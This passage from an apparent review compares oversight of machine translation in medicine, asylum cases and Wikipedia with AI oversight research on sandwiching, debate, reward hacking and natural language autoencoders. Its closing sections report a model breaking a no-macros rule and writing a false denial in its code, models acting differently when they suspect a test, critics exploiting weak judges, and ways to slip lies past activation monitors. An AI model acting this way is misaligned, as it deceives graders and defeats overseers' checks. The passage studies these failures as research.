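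Even a small amount of copying can change a ranking. Suppose 10% of the references are copied from engine A's output, the most that Goyal and colleagues' check allowed. Engine A scores 80 on those sentences and 30 on the rest, while a rival scores 33 on those sentences and 35 on the rest. Engine A then ranks first, with an average of 35 to the rival's 34.8, even though the rival scores higher on the 90% of sentences whose references were not copied.

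- Engine A averages 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35.0.
- The rival averages 0.1 × 33 + 0.9 × 35 = 34.8.

Engine A scores slightly higher overall, although it scores 5 points lower where a person wrote the reference independently. The copying check also doesn't detect a translator who edits an engine's output until the match falls below 50.

One way to keep machine translation from influencing the references is to start from texts that speakers produced themselves, such as recorded folktales, and have a bilingual person translate them into English. The originals can then serve as references for translation from English into the language. However, a system that translates folktales well may still do poorly on documents such as forms.

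### Language models as auditors

Some developers now have a language model audit their test data. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a small model to decide when to call a translation tool. A larger model translated most of the data from English and then back again, and a model compared the two English versions. The team chose this method because models can't reliably judge text in low-resource languages directly.

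For the final audit, however, Claude Opus read the low-resource text directly. It checked 2,289 items in 16 languages, including Aymara, Wolof and Ewe, and passed 98.4% of them. That total matches the combined number of mathematics, multiple-choice and translation items, so the audit seems to have left out the 800 instruction-following items in those languages.

Jayarao and colleagues prompted the model to check whether each text was in the right language, whether the answer had the right format and looked plausible, and whether the English original "relates" to the translation. A non-speaker could make most of these checks. They didn't ask the model whether the translation was accurate, complete or natural, and they gave it only the first 500 characters. The Jinghpaw sentence about the police would probably pass, since it relates to the original. They report the 98.4% as "fidelity", but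 say that the audit is no substitute for native speakers and that they did no human evaluation.

There is better evidence that the mathematics problems kept their meaning in translation. When it could use the translation tool freely, the small model solved 62.8% of them in the low-resource languages and 64.3% in the high-resource ones. If translation had often changed the numbers in the problems, the gap should have been wider. But the same large model wrote the translations and served as the tool, so it could have translated a consistently wrong word back to the right one and hidden the error, as can happen whenever a single system translates in both directions.

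*XHotpotQA* (2026), a set of questions that require facts from several passages, outlines a human audit in which two bilinguals score each item for adequacy and fluency and check its answer, names and numbers. A third person settles disagreements. The reviewers judge each item as a whole, because two sentences can each be fluent but translate the same name differently. Native speakers' review of *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, led to 2,894 approved corrections.

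Where a full review is too expensive, a few bilinguals can measure how much a model's audit misses. If the model catches a share *d* of the faulty items and never flags a good one, then

true share of faulty items = share flagged / *d*.

The model that Jayarao and colleagues used as an auditor flagged 1.6% of the items. If it catches 80% of faults, 2% of the items are faulty, but if it catches only 10%, then 16% are. To estimate the share it catches, a speaker of each language could plant 50 realistic errors, such as a dropped "not" or a swapped left and right, and count how many the model flags.

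## Reports from deployed systems

US emergency departments send patients home with written instructions. Doctors type part of these themselves, and many have used Google Translate when they could not get a translator in time. Several research teams have measured the errors in these kinds of translations. For asylum files, social media and Wikipedia, most of the evidence comes from individual cases that someone happened to notice.

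### Google Translate in the emergency department

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of discharge instructions (647 sentences) into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators then translated the results back into English. Two clinicians compared each back-translated sentence with the original, and a third settled their disagreements.

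Clinicians judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate. Fifteen Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese sentences (8%) could have caused significant harm. In one case, the original instruction was to "hold" a kidney medicine until speaking to the kidney doctor, meaning to stop taking it. It was translated as "keep" the medicine in Spanish and "keep taking" it in Chinese. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening.

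The set of instructions a patient takes home averaged between six and seven sentences in this sample. If the harmful errors were scattered at random, about 14% of the Spanish sets and 41% of the Chinese sets would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in badly written instructions, so the real shares may be lower.

The sentence rates could be too high or too low. Khoong and colleagues deliberately included many instructions about medication changes, which may have raised the rates. But a second translator reviewed only the back-translations that looked wrong, to check that the back-translator hadn't caused the error, so a bad Chinese sentence that a back-translator had silently repaired would have counted as accurate.

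Some of the errors began in the English source text. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and the translations referred to a patch or a spot. An English reader would have guessed the right word from the similar spelling, but the translations did not preserve that similarity.

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) tested translations of 20 common instructions into seven languages. They recruited 20 native speakers who also read English, and excluded health workers and professional interpreters. Each volunteer read the translations and explained in English what they meant, and a researcher recorded whether the translations had kept the original meaning.

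| Language | Volunteers | Meaning kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% | 87–98% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% | 80–96% |
| Korean | 2 | 82.5% | 67–93% |
| Chinese | 3 | 82% | 70–91% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 77.5% | 62–89% |
| Farsi | 2 | 67.5% | 51–81% |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% | 38–71% |

In the Armenian translation of a sentence about taking ibuprofen for pain, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile." The first Farsi worksheet was illegible because the software laid out the text from left to right. The researchers found this out when they showed it to a volunteer, but a doctor who knew no Farsi could have given it to a patient.

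The intervals are probably too narrow, because the two Armenian speakers judged the same 20 sentences, so their 40 answers were not independent. The percentages may also overstate how well the software translates, because the volunteers had lived in the United States for more than 20 years on average, and someone who knows English and American hospitals can often guess what a garbled instruction was meant to say.

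### Newer systems on the same task

Seattle Children's Hospital tested a translation program before deciding whether to use it. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 sets of the hospital's previously issued instructions into 148 sections. Professional translators scored a machine version and a human version of each section without knowing which was which. The next table gives the share with "clinically impactful" errors, meaning those that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

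| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, human | Whole sets, machine | Whole sets, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The 52% for Chinese doesn't mean that machine translation had got worse since 2019. Each section had 30 to 80 words, usually several sentences, and the definition of an impactful error included delays to care. The judges also read the Chinese directly. By the same standard, more than half of the professionally translated Chinese sets had an impactful error, so comparing human and machine translation is more informative than looking at either rate alone. The gap between them is very large for Somali.

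The program was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which is built only for translation. The hospital had also tried a language model, with two sets of instructions per language, but its staff preferred the translator and worried that a language model would invent text. They tried to improve the translator by giving it the hospital's own professionally translated documents. They could not do this for Somali, the language that needed it most, because Microsoft did not offer the option.

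Language models have had trouble with Somali too. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rate translations of 20 texts into six languages. GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for those by professional translators. In Bengali, which also has relatively little digital text for its number of speakers, GPT-4o scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will translate a language well or badly based on how much digital text the language has.

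When professional linguists corrected GPT-4o's drafts, the Armenian average rose to 3.9, higher than the average for translations done from scratch. Across all six languages, correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. The Armenian drafts needed so much work that correcting them saved less than two minutes.

The Somali results are odd. Linguists spent only 3.9 minutes correcting a draft, compared with 21 minutes on a full translation, although the drafts were among the worst. The corrected versions still scored below the professional translations for adequacy and fluency. Perhaps the linguists were efficient, but they may have accepted too much of the model's output. A hospital that only recorded whether a linguist had reviewed each text could not tell which had happened.

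Results for larger languages are better. In Kong, Fernandez and colleagues' *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, GPT-4 and Google Translate got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese, and fewer in Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6% or less. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Google Translate with professionals on 53 sets of instructions, with the doctors' spelling mistakes left in. In Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, both systems were "non-inferior" to the professionals for adequacy, meaning and severity of errors, and the judges often mistook machine translations for human ones.

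Whether a translation counts as "non-inferior" depends on how large a shortfall the researchers accept. That study allowed half a point on a five-point scale, while Martos and colleagues allowed 0.2. In Seattle, the machine's Spanish was 0.38 points less fluent than the professionals', which clearly failed the 0.2-point test but would have come close to passing the half-point one.

Finding no harmful errors in a small test is also weak evidence that a tool is safe. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had four sets of instructions translated into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT's 12 translations and a total of five in those by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot. But a tool that made harmful errors in one translation out of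 five would still produce 12 without any about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Jue (2026) gave the hospital's translators phrases that ChatGPT or Google Translate had produced, without showing them the English. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, the translators found nonsense and invented words from both programs. The check was small and informal and reported no error rates, but the translators, like most patients, couldn't use the English to guess what a phrase was supposed to mean.

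More recent models have been tested on a larger scale, but without human judges. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and back into English. They then used LaBSE, the similarity model that had failed on Kokborok, to compare the back-translations with the originals. Similarity averaged 0.952 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole and 0.948 for the high-resource languages. The researchers took this as a sign that the models keep medical meaning about equally well in both groups.

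A comparison in the same study casts doubt on that reading. Professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 when the models translated them back, while Claude's own scored 0.987. Claude may be better than professional translators, but round trips also favour literal translations. Using a different model for the return trip hardly changed the average, which makes it less likely that the models rely on private codes but doesn't remove the bias towards literal translation. Anyaegbuna and colleagues concede that these scores could miss an invented dose or a missing "not".

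Unlike a doctor's note about one patient, the leaflets were also public documents that already had professional translations in all eight languages, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Shuffling the sentences made no significant difference to the scores in 83% of the combinations of model and language, but Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%.

### When a reviewer is required but unavailable

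US health regulations, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition), require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex or technical language. Discharge instructions with drug doses seem to meet all three conditions.

The same rules apply to Spanish and Tigrinya, but hospitals can find a Spanish translator much more easily. Martos and colleagues report that a professional translation can arrive within two hours in exceptional cases but usually takes several days, by which time an emergency patient has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language, so for most patients the alternative to an unchecked translation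 is instructions in English.

HHS, the U.S. federal health department, says that language services must be accurate and timely. In urgent cases where the two conflict, its guidance lets a hospital use a machine translation first, provided that a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. That check may never happen if the hospital can't find a translator for the language, and it helps only if someone can then reach the patient with a correction.

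Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest that the review requirement may leave speakers of such languages with no translation, and raise the possibility of approving systems based on measured performance instead. They say their data can't justify relaxing the rule. Approval by performance would need trustworthy measurements for each language, which a hospital without a Tigrinya translator would also have trouble getting.

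Interpreters are a partial solution, because most US hospitals can reach one by phone. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the instructions in English while an interpreter explains them aloud, then asking the patient to repeat them in their own words. Jue recommends going through the instructions with an interpreter in front of the patient. Both methods can expose a misunderstanding before the patient leaves. With the first, however, the patient still takes home a page in English. An interpreter who speaks a language well may also not be used to reading medical text in it.

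Many doctors bypass the rules by pasting text into a free translation website. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* points out that hospitals can't audit this informal use. If no one saves the translation, a patient's complaint may be the only evidence of an error.

Federal agencies are moving towards more machine translation. A March 2025 executive order made English the country's official language. The Department of Justice then urged agencies to cut "non-essential" multilingual services and use technology for the rest, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The government's guide to translation technology advises involving a human translator. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that the department's memo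 covers federal agencies but doesn't change the duties of organisations that receive federal money, such as state and local health departments.

Hospitals also have little advice on how to review drafts. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* quotes a September 2025 paper that found no detailed federal or professional guidance on using language models for translation. Under a rule that requires a translator's review without saying how thorough it must be, four minutes on a bad Somali draft would count the same as eleven minutes on a bad Armenian one.

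### One asylum claim, two versions

Asylum applicants in the United States may tell the same story several times, in interviews and in writing, and officials look for contradictions. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who said in her interviews that she had been alone during a particular event. The English translation of her written statement seemed to place other people with her. The reporter, Andrew Deck, wrote that a judge considered the discrepancy serious enough to reject her claim.

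Uma Mirkhail, a crisis translator who specialises in Afghan languages, reviewed the documents in 2020. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 532*, an automated tool had allegedly changed "I" to "we". Anyone able to compare the Pashto statement with the English could have found the mistake, but it was discovered only after the refusal.

The officials noticed that the two accounts didn't match, much like a source text and a faulty back-translation, but they attributed the difference to the applicant instead of the software. A fluent "we" looks like something she wrote. If the tool had produced gibberish, someone would probably have asked for a new translation.

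According to Rest of World, a court denied the claim, but according to the database, a US agency did. The database also lists the tool's developer as unknown, so readers can't tell from this case which program is unsafe. Still, the case shows that one wrong pronoun can change how an official judges a person's honesty.

Other reports suggest that the problem is common. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation article carried by the Taipei Times (2023), a translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. PBS broadcast an interview about errors in Pashto and Dari files and in the Haitian Creole version of CBP One, a government app used at the US border.

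These reports are not fully independent, because the 40% estimate, the PBS interview and much of the Rest of World article all draw on Respond Crisis Translation, an organisation that provides human translators to refugees. It has published a warning, *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, which argues that translators are also losing their jobs to the technology. The organisation therefore has an interest in the question, but its translators are among the few people who read both versions of these files.

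The 40% figure may be high because of how cases reach a crisis translator. Suppose 10% of all Afghan files contain a serious translation problem, and such a file is six times as likely as any other to end up with this translator. The share among his cases would be

(0.1 × 6) / (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.4.

His estimate could be accurate for his own work and still be four times too high for asylum files in general. The only way to find out is to have people who know Pashto or Dari reread a random sample of files.

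### A greeting translated as a threat

On a social platform, thousands of people may see a translation error that the company running the system does not know about. In October 2017, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him, then released him a few hours later when they realised the mistake. Facebook apologised.

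Arabic is not a low-resource language, and any Arabic-speaking officer could have read the post before the arrest. The police, like the asylum judge, had a fluent translation and no obvious reason to doubt it. Facebook translated billions of posts, too many for people to check, and its software did not flag this translation as less certain than any other. The police learned of the error within hours because the man they had arrested could explain what he had written. Perhaps no one would have noticed a mistranslation that only made him look rude.

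The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) includes an arrest over a mistranslated greeting, evidence that was suppressed because a machine failed to convey a police officer's question, and an international broadcaster that dropped an AI translation service after a politically explosive mistake. In the evidence case, a court had a reason to examine the translation closely. Each error made the list because it had a visible consequence.

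### Wikipedia editions with few readers

Errors can last much longer on Wikipedia, because nobody has to use a bad article. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. The teenager had been editing it for about seven years, largely by looking up English words in an online dictionary and replacing them one by one. No translation system was involved, but the result was similar, with Scots-looking words in English sentences. Scots speakers could easily have noticed, but most also read English and could consult the much larger English Wikipedia. After the story spread, speakers and volunteers began correcting and deleting the articles.

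Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that people who weren't fluent had also used machine translation to write much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, leaving it full of grammatical errors and meaningless words. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), Kenneth Wehr took charge of the edition about four years earlier and began by deleting almost everything. Wehr grew up in Germany and had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic.

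New articles kept arriving after the old ones were deleted. On 12 September 2025, MF-W (2025), a contributor to the Wikimedia projects, proposed closing the edition and moving what was left to the Incubator, a site for trial editions. MF-W wrote that early Greenlandic translation programs, and later Google Translate, had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. One active administrator was left to find and delete it. Closing the edition in 2025 stopped the bad text but also removed a place where Greenlandic speakers could have written better articles.

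Other small editions may be in a similar state. Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that they estimated 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Their estimates cover whole editions, unlike the asylum translator's figure, which covers only his own cases. The magazine's audit of the Inuktitut edition estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. Developers who train on Wikipedia may then feed these errors into the next translation system.

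A language with few speakers can avoid this outcome. Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland, had fewer than 350 speakers in the 1990s and now has about 500 by expert estimates, far fewer than Greenlandic. Zinna (2025), in *How do you save a language from extinction?*, credits Wikipedia with some help in the revival. A Wikipedia edition seems to need a few committed people who know the language more than it needs a large population of possible readers.

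### Why failures and successes reach the public unequally

An incident becomes public only if someone notices the error and has a reason to report it. If an organisation issues *N* translations, a share *e* of them are seriously wrong, and each wrong one has a chance *s* of leading to a report, the expected number of reports is

N × e × s.

Suppose a hospital issues 10,000 leaflets in Spanish and 200 in Somali, and 2% of the Spanish leaflets and 50% of the Somali ones are seriously wrong. If one in 20 of the seriously wrong leaflets leads to a complaint, the hospital will receive about ten complaints about the Spanish and five about the Somali. Spanish will look like the bigger problem, although a Somali patient is 25 times as likely to receive a seriously wrong leaflet. Somali patients may also be less likely to complain if they have to do so in English, which would hide the problem further.

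Correct translations don't generate incident reports, so the published record leans toward failures. Minnesota provides a rare published example of routine use that seems to go well: its staff check ChatGPT's Hmong drafts in half the time a translation used to take. The favourable hospital studies also help balance the record, but they cover mainly Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, and they measure translators' opinions of a text, not whether patients took the right dose.

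A hospital could estimate its own error rate if it kept a copy of every translation it gave out. If a qualified translator read 60 texts chosen at random and found no serious errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of its translations were seriously wrong, assuming the translator missed nothing. At the seven minutes per text that Brewster and colleagues measured for corrections, the review would take about seven hours. A visiting Somali or Tigrinya translator could therefore finish it in a day, even if the hospital could never hire one to check each leaflet before the patient went home.

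## What this record says about overseeing AI systems

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Machine translation seems to be an existing example. A clinic without a Somali reader can't assess a Somali leaflet, and a manager may be no better able to assess an AI system's research plan. Both instead rely on proxy scores, consistency checks, laypeople with some help, and a few experts. If the two cases are alike in these ways, the failures found in translation will probably occur in AI oversight too.

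Overseers are in that position for only part of what AI systems do. When the answer to a mathematical problem is already known, a program can check the AI's answer against it, and nobody has to rely on a proxy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give examples of tasks without such a check, including summarizing long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing trade-offs between values. Christiano meant his Klingon problem to stand for such tasks.

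The comparison is strongest for failures that follow from how a check works. A round-trip check, for example, misses any error that the return step consistently reverses, whatever the input. Error rates don't carry over, so the share of harmful sentences in Google's Chinese translations is no guide to how often a chatbot gives bad legal advice. To learn how common a failure is in AI oversight, researchers have to study AI systems directly, and several teams have begun to.

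### Non-experts supervising a stronger model

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who only grade the result at the end. If a method keeps succeeding, people might later trust it on tasks where no expert is good enough to grade.

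The physician trial nearly fits this form. The non-experts were physicians who knew no Chinese, the model was Google Translate, and three bilingual physicians supplied the right answers. But the physicians could only accept or refuse a translation, whereas Cotra's non-experts may retrain the model or question it. And while the back-translations were made without expert help, the quality estimates involved some, which the rule forbids, because the team had used a bilingual physician's assessments to set the cut-offs.

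*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment, which used answer keys in place of experts. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. With the assistant, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without help.

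Those results come from four people per task. The team had hired five for each but excluded the best, who had outscored the model without help. The exclusion fits the design, which requires non-experts, but four people are too few to show how much a typical person would gain.

An average score can also hide the mistakes that matter most. In the physician trial, quality estimates raised the overall score but also let more of the dangerous translations through. A multiple-choice test counts every wrong answer equally, so Bowman and colleagues' averages can't show whether the assistant helped people avoid the worst errors.

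### Debate with human and AI judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that when Khan and colleagues tried consultancy with language models in 2024, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. Debate did better in that study, where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Another 2024 study used weak language models as judges and found that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

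Newer experiments use harder material and record what judges believed beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments, and chose again.

| What the judges read | Right before | Right after |
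|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with several judges and weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows were statistically significant. But the 507 participants were spread over five experiments, about a hundred in each, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Guessing would give 50%, so judges who had read a debate were not clearly better than guessers. They had also started 10 points behind the group with a single adviser, which left them more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related points, but their test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise in the third row could easily be chance.

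A single AI adviser can make people's judgments less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from an AI adviser. When the adviser disagreed with their first opinion, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people who held mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. In the trial of Spanish translations, a language model's confident assessment likewise led people to abandon correct decisions, and in both experiments people had no good way to check the advice that persuaded them.

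Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. Both models answered about 85% of the questions correctly before reading anything, so the human results are a better guide to how debate affects judges who don't know the subject.

### Training a model to satisfy a weaker judge

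Choosing translations by a metric favours those that the metric overrates. Kenton and colleagues observed the same effect when training a language model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution, and training rewarded the solutions it accepted. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions, but the share that were correct began to fall.

The team then added a critic, a second copy of the model that was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

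| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checking against the true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

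In early runs the critic also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though they acknowledge that some errors take longer to explain. They could detect the problem because mathematics has right answers to check against. A team training a Fongbe translator against an AI judge would have had to ask Fongbe speakers to detect the same problem.

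All these experiments test a method on problems with known answers, in the hope of using it where nobody knows the answer. Translation researchers have already tried something similar by applying COMET22 to languages outside its training data. They learned how badly it did in Luo only because they could ask Luo speakers. AI oversight has to bridge a gap in ability instead of a gap between languages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

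### Translating a model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Safety teams want to read them because a model's written reasoning may leave out important information. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

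A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description *z* of an activation *h*. The reconstructor, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between *h* and R(*z*), and the team reports the fraction of variance explained:

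FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The team's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is a round-trip check in which the activation is the source text, the description is the translation, and the rebuilt activation is the back-translation. The score compares the original activation with the rebuilt one, but a safety team reads only the description.

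Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can show whether the description means what it seems to mean. Let π be a consistent relabelling, such as swapping "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and let the reconstructor undo the swap before it starts. Then

R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z),

so the score stays the same while a human reader learns the opposite of the truth. The eye drops for the wrong eye passed their round trip for the same reason.

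*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes of this kind in all five standard training runs, in experiments with artificial data where the true content of every activation was known. The remedy was to swap in an independent reconstructor, which resembles using another company's system for the back-translation. The share of coded wording that affected the result then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

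Codes seem less common in NLAs for real language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and each change lowered the FVE only slightly. These changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording, but a code that consistently swapped one meaning for another could still have worked. Denamganaï found some private conventions in one of two publicly released NLAs, but these conventions didn't explain that NLA's errors.

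A more common failure is a description that gets the general subject right and the details wrong. The study *how robust are natural language autoencoders* began training one NLA on sensible guesses about what a model might be thinking and another on deliberately false ones. The first reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 and the second 0.68. Claude checked the finished descriptions against the text and found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. The study used one small model and little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but far more of its claims were plausible, with 64% of those about themes and only 24% of those about details.

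Dingeto replaced single claims with false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The test misses many claims that do matter, so the true share is probably higher, but text with a high score can still contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims. They advise reading for themes and for claims that recur at several neighbouring words.

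### Checking the descriptions by other means

Since reconstruction can't establish that a description is true, researchers look for outside evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The team confirmed this hypothesis by searching the training data, where they found questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

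Evaluators can also change what a model should be thinking and see whether the descriptions change with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote safety tests to look more like ordinary requests, and after that the descriptions mentioned being tested equally often or less often. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". When the models read identical text, the descriptions named the right secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. An NLA that only restated the text could not have produced a different word for each model.

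Denamganaï set a harder test, in which an AI judge had to tell the true account of a conversation from several fluent false ones. On a scale where 0% is the result with unrelated evidence and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another when it read the NLA's descriptions, and between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation itself. A safety team needs the NLA for things the conversation doesn't reveal, so Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions would show that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

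The descriptions can still help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer facts such as a writer's native language. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the writer's text. Claude Opus 4.8 did even better with the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model would not have needed the descriptions for this task.

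After the first 100 of 500 training rounds, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing used that reward throughout, the NLA learned to write vague, hedged descriptions, which are harder to prove false. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations, because overseers may catch fewer problems by reading only what models write.

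### Where translation is the easier case, and where it is harder

Qualified speakers exist for nearly every language an agency needs, even if finding them takes time and money. Researchers can therefore measure how often a back-translation or a metric misleads people. Nobody can read a model's activations, so researchers can verify claims about them only when other evidence settles the question. Much of today's AI work is more like translation, because a lawyer or an engineer could check a sample of it.

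Translation is also easier because a translation system doesn't normally aim to deceive its judge. Some AI systems have done things that look like deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training exercise in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. In the NLA's descriptions, the line was a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

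This weakens random sampling, a remedy that works well for translation. A hospital can estimate its error rate from a random sample of leaflets because the software translates a leaflet the same way whether or not anyone will check it. An AI system that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected a test, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote down this suspicion. An overseer therefore can't assume that errors found in an audit represent those in ordinary use. Checks that catch honest mistakes may also miss deliberate errors. Dingeto found that an adversary could insert a lie into a description and still avoid about 87% of the loss in reconstruction score that the lie would have caused.

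Translation is harder to check than code or proofs. A programmer can run code, and a proof checker can verify every step of an argument, even one that no human understands. No program can verify in the same way that a Hausa leaflet gives the right dose. The translation record is therefore a poor guide to overseeing work that machines can verify, but a better guide to overseeing advice, summaries and research plans.

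Many tasks fall between these. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) sets up a sandwiching experiment with people who ask an AI system for software but can't fully specify what they want or reliably verify what they get. Tests can show that the software runs without errors, but an expert has to judge whether it does what the user had in mind. The experiment brings in the expert only to grade the finished product.
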